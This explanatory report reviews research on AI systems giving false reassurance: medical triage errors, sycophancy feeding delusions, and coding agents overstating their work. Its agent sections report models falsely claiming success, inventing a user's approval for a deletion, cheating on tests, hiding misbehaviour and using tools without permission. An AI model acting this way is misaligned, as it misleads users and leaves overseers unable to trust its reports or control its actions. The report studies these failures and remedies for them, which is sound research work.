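In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 patient descriptions to six other models, leaving out the variations in race, sex and so on. They changed the case wording and the answer format separately. The table shows the results for the four emergency descriptions.

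| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter only | 21% |

The format closest to ordinary use produced the most apparent errors, but in every error in the third row, the model had advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers also included advice on when to go to hospital, such as if a blood sugar reading was high. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

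These answers are much less falsely reassuring than the 50% figure suggests. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that its 33 errors were equally harmless. And an instruction to go to hospital if a reading is high protects only people who take the reading and act on it.

Some newer models have done better on a different set of questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how three of them answered patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 7 of 150 responses and too high in 8, so it showed no general tendency to reassure. Grok 4.1 rated it too low in 20 and too high in 11. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 rated urgency too low in 4 of 50 responses and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. A commercial general-purpose chatbot can evidently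 play down symptoms only seldom, although 4 in 50 is still a lot when a mistake could be fatal.

### Good advice that people did not use

Testing a chatbot on complete descriptions of patients doesn't show what happens when patients write their own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked what care they would seek and which conditions they suspected. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

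When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, the models did so in 66–73% of cases, and the participants themselves named one in fewer than 34.5%. More than half of this drop therefore occurred after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time when working alone, while the people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

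Participants who used their normal sources chose the level of care about as well as those who used chatbots, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate urgency. Those using GPT-4o and Llama 3 rated it slightly higher than the group without a chatbot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbots did not improve people's decisions, but there is no sign here that they made people feel safer than an internet search would have.

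False reassurance occurred in individual conversations. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some participants asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which a sycophantic model would tend to answer with yes. One explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". These examples fit claim 4, about users' response to reassurance, but they come from a reading of just 30 conversations.

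The study points mainly to poor communication. In 16 of those 30 conversations, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and a model can give false comfort because the user doesn't mention a symptom. Bean and colleagues also note that developers may prefer cautious chatbots that send people to a doctor, an incentive that runs counter to seeking approval.

OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns, according to Michigan Public. This is a fair point, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, but a newer model would not necessarily be better at getting the facts from a frightened patient. In the same report, Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots because he considers their advice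 much better than nothing. Bean and colleagues' results don't contradict him, because people in their comparison group could look for advice on the internet and often used the National Health Service website. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard, recommends using chatbots before or after an appointment but discourages using them to judge an emergency.

### Fewer medical disclaimers

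A disclaimer can correct a false sense of security about an AI system by reminding people that no doctor has checked the answer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released over four years and counted the answers that contained such a disclaimer.

| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
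|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The steady decline depends partly on which models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one from 2022. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, so if all nine models counted equally, the other eight averaged about 1%. Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers on interpretations of medical images fell to 1.05% in 2025. This cannot be a simple average of the four models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Even if the other three models added none, the average would be about 10%.

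Disclaimers became rare in answers to medical questions, and the cause is unknown. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models may prioritise fluency and engagement, but acknowledge that companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell which changes were responsible. Training on approval could have contributed, since human raters and reward models have given lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. But models that interpreted images more accurately tended to use fewer disclaimers, so developers may have removed warnings that seemed less necessary.

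The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so it doesn't show whether chatbots now give this advice less often. Winters alleges that this happened in his conversations with ChatGPT. "I am not a doctor" is a weak safeguard if it appears on every answer, because it doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

### Unreliable warnings in a crisis

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 224 messages from imaginary patients who described suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 responses. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal test results, the banner never appeared, although blood tests can't show that someone is safe from suicide.

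In the supplement's figures, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a method in mind (17%) and 25 of 128 responses to the others (20%). This small difference offers little support for the researchers' description of the pattern as inverted, with the banner appearing more reliably for patients who had no method in mind. The real problem is that the banner appears so unpredictably that a person in crisis, or a relative who expects the system to step in, can't rely on it.

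A missing banner doesn't mean the answer was reassuring. All the responses to the patient who had thought about pills recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the study's doctors considered acceptable. A missing banner also isn't evidence that the model was trained on approval, since the banner may come from a separate safety system.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help people much in judging whether its answer is safe. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated too low. If these mistakes were no more likely to carry a high rating than other answers, all 23 would still be rated high about 36% of the time, so the chatbots were not noticeably more confident when they were wrong.

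### Delusions in long conversations

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT harms or helps these people, because they may already be ill when they turn to it, and some may find help through it.

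*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots sometimes also dismissed evidence against what the user believed.

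In these conversations, the false reassurance is that the user is thinking clearly, even when the belief itself is frightening. This kind of validation was common in the logs, but they can't be used to estimate how often such conversations go wrong, because everyone in the sample had already reported harm. Clinical case series have the same limitation, since they start with people who have become ill. The most common type of sycophancy in the study was summarising what the user had said, which appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. Good therapists do this too, so its frequency is not in itself evidence of harm.

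*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulations to test whether sycophancy could lead to delusion even in people who reason perfectly. A spiral counts as "catastrophic" if the user becomes at least 99% sure of something false. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, and it happened more often as sycophancy increased. Chatbots that invented evidence caused some spirals even when they weren't trying to agree with the user, but they caused significantly more when they were.

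A simpler example shows why. Suppose a user is undecided about a false claim, and honest replies support the correct side 60% of the time. The user assumes every reply is honest, so each one multiplies or divides the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Once the replies supporting the claim outnumber those against it by 12, the odds in its favour are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and the user is more than 99% sure of it. Now suppose a fixed share of the chatbot's replies instead support whichever side the user currently favours. The table shows how many users would eventually become this sure of the false claim if the conversation continued indefinitely.

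| Replies that support the user's current view | Users who become 99% sure of the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 34% |
| All | 40% |

The first reply supports the wrong conclusion 40% of the time. An honest chatbot usually corrects the error later, while a fully sycophantic one keeps reinforcing it. The other 60% of the sycophantic chatbot's users become just as sure of the right conclusion, but only because it reinforced the first reply they got.

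The example and the simulations show what sycophancy could do, but not how often it happens. They also don't include any training, so they can't show where the sycophancy came from. Real users can talk to friends or notice that the chatbot always agrees with them, and someone who talked to it for an hour would be in less danger than someone who talked to it for weeks.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that false reassurance comes largely from training on approval. When people rate one reply at a time, they tend to score validating replies highly, and the ratings give the model no signal that the conversation as a whole is going badly. In one press account they cite, a user asked a chatbot for sanity checks and admitted to growing stress, but it remained just as enthusiastic. A person in that position could conclude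 that they were sane and that the chatbot would have told them if they weren't.

The argument is plausible, and the withdrawn GPT-4o update gives it some support. But the cases Anderson and colleagues describe come from journalists and families, who could see what the chatbot wrote but not how the company had trained it. Nobody knows how the same people would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot, or with none. The lawsuits some families have brought face the same difficulty. Companies could get better evidence from their A/B tests by checking whether signs of crisis became more common among users given the more agreeable version.

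### Which findings point to training on approval?

From strongest to weakest, the findings support a link to training on approval in this order:

1. **Delusional conversations.** The sycophancy is visible in the logs, there is a worked-out route from sycophancy to false certainty, and the GPT-4o update gives some reason to think that user ratings can contribute to it. No study has connected these steps in the same users.
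2. **Missing disclaimers.** Their decline fits raters' dislike of expressed doubt, but more accurate models or a deliberate decision by developers could also explain it.
3. **Dismissive relatives and friends.** Their remarks changed some of ChatGPT Health's recommendations, which sycophancy could explain, but almost as many changes were towards more urgent care as towards less.
4. **Emergencies rated too low.** Some of the answers were plainly reassuring, but the same system sent most patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor.
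5. **Missing crisis banners and uninformative confidence ratings.** Both can give people false comfort about the system, but neither study offers evidence that approval was the cause.
6. **Poor decisions by people using chatbots.** Bean and colleagues' participants often left out symptoms or failed to use a correct suggestion, and both can happen with a chatbot that nobody has tuned to please.

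## Do coding assistants and agents overstate the quality of their work?

People can run code to see whether it works, which should keep false reassurance from lasting long, but this is less true when they hand a whole task to a coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, changing them and running tests, and then reports what it did. Users often read only this report, because reading all the code would take much of the time they hoped to save. If training rewards an agent for satisfying the person who reads the report, it can reinforce claims of success even when the work is faulty.

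### How much is a report of success worth?

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks and truthfully reports each of these successes. When it fails, it sometimes admits this and sometimes claims to have succeeded. If f is the share of failures that it reports as successes, the probability that a reported success is real is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2f).

If f is 5%, about 99% of reported successes are real. If f is 65%, only 86% are.

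A more capable agent can be harder to rely on if it misreports more of its failures. A hypothetical agent that completes 90% of its tasks but reports 65% of its failures as successes would leave the user with six or seven unknown failures in every 100 tasks. An agent that completes 80% and misreports 5% of its failures would leave only one. A test that counted only completed tasks would rank the first agent higher.

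### An early experiment on insecure code

The best-known experiment on programmers' misplaced confidence predates today's agents. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours to solve programming problems with security risks. They randomly assigned 33 to have an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the internet. The table adds up the researchers' categories across the five problems they scored. The remaining solutions were partly secure, had lesser faults or were impossible to judge.

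| Problem | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Restrict access to files | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

People with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five problems. The paper's abstract calls their code significantly less secure, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that. When the researchers combined all five problems and adjusted for experience, the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). For the database problem, the paper's text gives 7% as the share of people without the assistant who wrote code open to a common attack, but its table gives 21%. With the table's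 figure, the difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

On every problem, people with the assistant rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, average confidence that it was secure was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. But only two people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption code, so this second comparison means little.

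On the file problem, people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more (an average of 4.0) than those who wrote secure code (1.5). Trust may have made people careless, or those who knew more about security may have trusted the assistant less and written better code. Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of secure solutions differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested.

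The assistant's code could reassure people without any praise from the assistant, because a program that runs can look finished even when it isn't safe. One participant fixed an error message, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it with a security flaw that those tests could not detect. This gives some support to claim 4, that users take reassurance as a sign of reliability and check less. The experiment did not test claim 2, that optimising for approval raises reassurance faster than reliability, because it did not compare assistants trained for approval with assistants that weren't. A model trained on public code could have learned insecure patterns from that code.

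Later results are mixed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure code suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, and an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. That experiment used only C and a weaker model. Perry and colleagues, who found no clear harm on their own C problem, call the experiment's results inconclusive.

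Many programmers also know about the problem. In an industry survey cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, 56.4% of software professionals said insecure suggestions from AI assistants were common. Knowing this doesn't ensure they check each suggestion, but it makes general overconfidence less likely. All these figures describe tools that mostly suggested pieces of code, so they are a poor guide to how secure current agents' work is.

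### Do newer models admit failures?

In one of Anthropic's tests of honesty about programming work, a model has to summarise the record of a coding session containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as failed tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

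In the example above, a reported success can be trusted about 99% of the time at one of those rates and 86% of the time at the other. But the test uses records written in advance, and a model may disclose its own failures less often than those in a record it was given. The test also covers only sessions that contain hidden failures, so the rates don't measure the share of all reports that are false.

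In another Anthropic test, the model receives defective data and faulty code for processing it, and fails if it reports the resulting numbers without mentioning the problem. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 was the first of its models never to do this. The result does not rule out other kinds of misreporting, but it is evidence that more capable models need not be worse at admitting problems.

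A model can become more honest about finishing its work without becoming more honest in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished simulated tasks. It was about as likely as most earlier models, though significantly less likely than Claude Opus 5, to use answers leaked into its coding environment without telling the user. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to make deliberately false statements when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low.

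Anthropic found a different kind of misreporting when it monitored internal use. In one case, a deletion required the user's approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user approved it. In another, the model was counting unanswered alerts, and it reset the count after falsely claiming that someone had told it "well done Claude!" A user who relied on either report would have been misled about what had happened. Anthropic found various attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

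Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, got the best overall score so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are a useful test here because an agent that can't succeed must either admit it or give a misleading report. However, the overall score covers many kinds of behaviour, so customers can't use it to work out how often the model is right when it says a task is finished.

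METR (2026), an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research, but did not assess its alignment, which includes honesty about its work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. That resistance protects against people who want to misuse the model, but it does not show a customer whether the model's account of a software repair is honest.

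Tests with known failures are better evidence of a model's honesty than a fall in the number of deceptions that monitors detect. That number would also fall if the model got better at hiding failures. In a test with planted failures, researchers already know what an honest summary should mention, so a model that hid the failures would have a higher measured rate of dishonesty.

### How cheating changes a measure of ability

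A developer that judges an agent only by its test scores can also get a false sense of security. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does software tasks. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

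METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On its standard setup, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate depended mostly on how it counted the cheating attempts.

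| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An agent's measured success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% (50 out of 70) if we discard the cheating attempts. Discarding them overstates the agent's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks that it could not otherwise solve.

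METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often the agent does what it was asked. This can understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been available. Undetected cheating would overstate it, since it would count as success under all three methods.

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative longer tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tests can measure reliably. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. It also notes that a task's wording and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model may cheat less in another setting.

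Cheating on a test is different from lying to a user about the result. But METR also saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, some of them in incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed these incidents, and said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

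This argument gives a reason to check whether a model behaves better when it can't notice or influence the check. It doesn't mean that every improvement is bad news or that no evidence could reassure us. METR had to let OpenAI review and approve its post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra

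In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

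The new model was better at completing difficult tasks without help, so this is a real example of a more capable model giving less dependable reports. The public accounts give no rates for either version, so we can't use the formula for reported successes to work out whether users would have been worse off.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping agents within their limits and avoiding "laziness", when an agent gives up too easily. A provider that rewards persistence could accidentally reward an agent for pretending to have finished, but OpenAI has not said this happened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to investigate the cause and use the same base model for later versions.

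The cancellation is evidence against a strong form of claim 1, that providers gain when people approve of their systems and rely on them. OpenAI cancelled the imminent release of a model that customers might well have liked. It did so after a series of security incidents involving its agents, when another failure could have seriously harmed the company. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as objecting to both the model's behaviour and how it reported its work to users, so we can't tell whether misleading reports alone would have stopped the release.

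### Error, faulty grading and approval

An agent may wrongly report success through an honest mistake, such as misreading a test result or assuming that passing a few tests proves the program works. Such a report can do as much harm as a deliberately false one, but it doesn't show that training favoured reassurance. If the agent recorded the failure in its notes but left it out of its report, an honest mistake is much less likely.

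A faulty automatic grader can also teach an agent to cheat. If a program gives credit whenever the tests pass, an agent earns the same credit for fixing the code, writing special answers for those tests or weakening the tests. The credit doesn't depend on whether a person likes the result. Anthropic found such a fault while training Mythos 5.1. Some computer tasks showed a login screen without supplying the login details, and training rewarded the model for getting past it anyway. The company removed these tasks from later training.

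To see whether the behaviour carried over to other computer tasks, Anthropic tested its models on some without the grading fault. Every model guessed at login details in every attempt. This is consistent with the models having learned a general habit from faulty grading, but a comparison with a model that had never trained on such tasks would be stronger evidence. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 often reasoned about how a grader would score its programming work, even when the task did not mention a grader. It believes the model did not exploit the grader in most of these cases.

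Overstatement would support claim 2 if it came from rewarding agents for human approval. People who see only an agent's report may rate a false claim of success higher than an honest admission of failure. Williams and colleagues' simulated booking task produced such false claims. Wen and colleagues' programming task is weaker evidence here because it used an automatic test in place of human raters.

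Researchers could train two copies of the same coding agent to test whether false claims of success come from human approval or from faulty grading. People would rate the first copy on its reports alone, and the second on its reports, its code and the results of tests it could not change. If false claims increased only in the first copy, approval based on reports would be the likely cause. The published evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra and the Claude models includes no such comparison.

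The cheating that METR measured looks more like a result of automatic grading than of human approval, since the model exploited tests without needing to please a reader. The misleading reports from GPT-6.1 Astra could have come from either. The two causes can also overlap, because a reward model trained on people's choices is itself an automatic grader. If those people preferred confident reports they had not checked, training with the reward model could teach an agent to write confident reports even though no person ever read its work.

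## What can developers change, and does it work?

Thumbs-up ratings and return visits are easy to collect, but both can rise while a system becomes more reassuring than it should be. Developers who want to prevent this can measure something else, change what training rewards, redesign what users see, or set different aims for the product. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from small experiments.

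### Measuring overreliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of a system's answers that users accept, but it can hide overreliance completely. Suppose two versions of an assistant each give 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users accept | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
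| Agreement | 80% | 80% |

A company that tracked only agreement would see no difference, even though users of version B act on eight times as many mistakes and reject more of the good advice.

As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, agreement also counts people who would have given the same answer without any help. Some researchers therefore record each person's answer before and after the advice. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the weight of advice:

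(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses 40, is advised that the answer is 60 and settles on 55, their weight of advice is 0.75. This measures how far they moved towards the advice, but not whether the advice was good enough to justify the move.

Reliance is harder to measure in conversations because a user may keep a chatbot's plan but reject one of its claims, and an early suggestion may shape every later question. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the system's text users keep in their final version, how reliance changes during a conversation, and whether people click on sources. They also propose controlled studies in which researchers plant errors and compare how often people rely on the system's answers with how often those answers are right.

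Planted errors don't help with questions that have no agreed answer. Tests of sycophancy used to check mainly whether a model agreed with false claims, according to The Decoder's report on work by Cheng and colleagues. Testers can't check a reply such as "you did what was right for you" against a known fact.

For such questions, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by its outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. They would count it as overreliance if someone relied on the system and did not achieve what they wanted. This definition is too simple for individual cases, because a person who sensibly trusts a 95% reliable system will sometimes get a bad result. It works better for comparing large groups, because luck should affect each group about equally.

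A developer could combine these methods by randomly assigning similar people to one of two versions of an assistant. The developer would ask them how often they think the assistant is right, count how many wrong answers they act on, and contact them again some weeks later. If one version raised people's estimate of its reliability by ten points but its actual reliability by only two, the developer would have directly measured the gap between the two increases. Planting medical errors in a live product would be unethical, so any test that does this needs volunteers who are told the truth before they can act on the advice.

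The test should also be run on the product that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through the chat interface and some through the API, the connection that programmers use. Results from the API differed from those in the chat product, so a developer or outside auditor who tests only the API may misjudge how the chat product behaves.

### Letting raters see the consequences

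Raters who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it have to predict the outcome, and the answer itself can make them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), in which raters see a simulated outcome before they judge the answer.

The method has four steps:

1. The assistant advises a real or simulated user.
2. The user decides what to do.
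3. A separate model simulates the consequences.
4. The rater scores the advice in the light of those consequences, and training proceeds as usual.

In the third step, the simulator must not see the conversation. The assistant's advice can still change what the user does, but it can't make the simulated result of that choice look better than it is. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator is acceptable because the assistant gains nothing by distorting the simulator's forecasts.

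Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The $500 model lacks it and the $800 model has it. If the assistant falsely says the $500 model meets the customer's needs, the customer buys it and rates the advice 5 out of 5. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys the $800 model and rates the advice 4. With these ratings as rewards and β = 1 in the RLHF formula, training multiplies the odds of the false answer relative to the true one by exp(5 − 4), or about 2.7.

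With hindsight, the customer learns that the $500 television can't show 8K and lowers the rating to 1. Training now divides the odds of the false answer by exp(4 − 1), or about 20.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in the simulated shop that *Machine Bullshit* also uses, and in similar settings for restaurants and courses. They used Llama-3.1-70B as both the rater and the simulator. They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with hindsight. Utility was −1 if a purchase lacked the required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

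| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who wanted to return the item | 64% | 23% |

Users were almost as satisfied with the more honest assistant in the short term as with the other version. A company that compared the two by thumbs-up ratings would see hardly any difference and might choose the worse one.

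These shoppers were following assigned requirements and choosing among pre-written replies, so they had less reason than real customers to resent bad news. The benefits outside the shopping task were also uneven. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. Its average score for avoiding false statements went from 0.44 to 0.43 with immediate ratings and to 0.50 with hindsight.

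Ratings given in hindsight may also fail when disasters are rare. Suppose one lump in ten is dangerous. Patients told "don't worry" rate the advice 5 if they turn out to be fine and 1 if they don't, an average of 4.6. If patients told "see a doctor" all give 4, training still favours false comfort, even though every rater knew the outcome. A five-point scale is too narrow to reflect how much worse a missed cancer is than a wasted appointment. Developers would have to weight outcomes by their seriousness, which the shop experiment did not require.

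### Rewarding honest doubt

Where questions have known answers, developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. A standard way to do this is to score each answer as

1 − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.76 on average if it says 60%, and only 0.64 if it says 95%.

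*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also tested two corrections for reward models' bias towards high stated confidence. One taught the reward model to prefer high confidence only when it accompanied the better answer. The other raised or lowered the reward for stated confidence depending on whether the answer scored above the recent average. Both reduced calibration error in small Llama and Mistral models, with little or no loss in answer quality. The experiments measured the models' stated confidence scores but did not test whether users would check the doubtful answers.

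Developers can also give credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which deducts points for wrong answers, can serve as a training reward as well as a test. OpenAI reported results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the rest. A test that counted only right answers would rank the second model slightly lower, even though it made about a third as many mistakes. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't attribute the drop in mistakes to any one change in training.

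When a model abstains, a user who wanted an answer doesn't get one. If human raters mark down "I don't know", as they have marked down other expressions of doubt, a later round of training may undo the improvement.

### Taking flattery out of the reward

The most direct response to harmful user ratings is to ignore them or give them less weight. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, removing the smaller of the two weights on predicted hearts would have reduced the number of hearts by about 9% and avoided some loss of helpfulness and safety.

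Dropping user ratings from training may not be enough, since the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Paid annotators can also prefer answers that agree with them, and a model may learn to agree from ordinary text. A developer could therefore keep the ratings but penalise flattery separately.

CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) presents a method by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman for reducing behaviour that RLHF doesn't discourage enough, such as sycophancy. A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Here it detects signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward when they appear. For example, if a flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher than a candid one but incurs a penalty 0.8 points larger, the candid answer ends up 0.3 points ahead. The method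 reduced sycophancy in several open models.

A badly chosen penalty could also apply when a model agrees with a user who is right. More recent work suggests that developers can avoid this. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026, in which four researchers found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the other two.

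If this also works in commercial systems, a provider could keep a friendly tone and remove only the unjustified agreement. That might avoid some of the drop in ratings that Naveed and Fain found for their objective persona.

A simpler option is to rephrase the user's message and leave the model unchanged. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a message affects how sycophantic the reply is. Users could write "is this rash serious?" instead of "I'm sure this rash is nothing". Confident users are the least likely to think of this, but a provider could have the system turn such statements into questions before answering.

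### Changing what users see

An assistant can tell users when an answer is doubtful. In Sunnie Kim and colleagues' 2024 study "I'm Not Sure, But...", 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though still some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

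So a short warning can reduce overreliance, although its exact wording matters. Warnings help most when they appear on the answers that need checking. In the earlier example, a check costs $10 and an undetected error costs $100. Suppose the assistant is 96% reliable on the topics behind 80 of 100 answers and 60% reliable on the topics behind the other 20, and the user trusts every answer that doesn't carry a warning.

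| Warning | What the user does | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing | $11.20 |
| On every answer, and the user heeds it | Checks everything | $10.00 |
| On every answer, and the user ignores it | Checks nothing | $11.20 |
| Only on the 20 doubtful answers | Checks those 20 | $5.20 |

A warning on every answer has little net benefit even if people obey it, because they waste effort checking good answers. Some would stop using the system altogether, even for topics on which it is reliable. Targeted warnings are much better, but they require a way to tell where the model is weak. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the model's internal probabilities can help with this, though far from perfectly.

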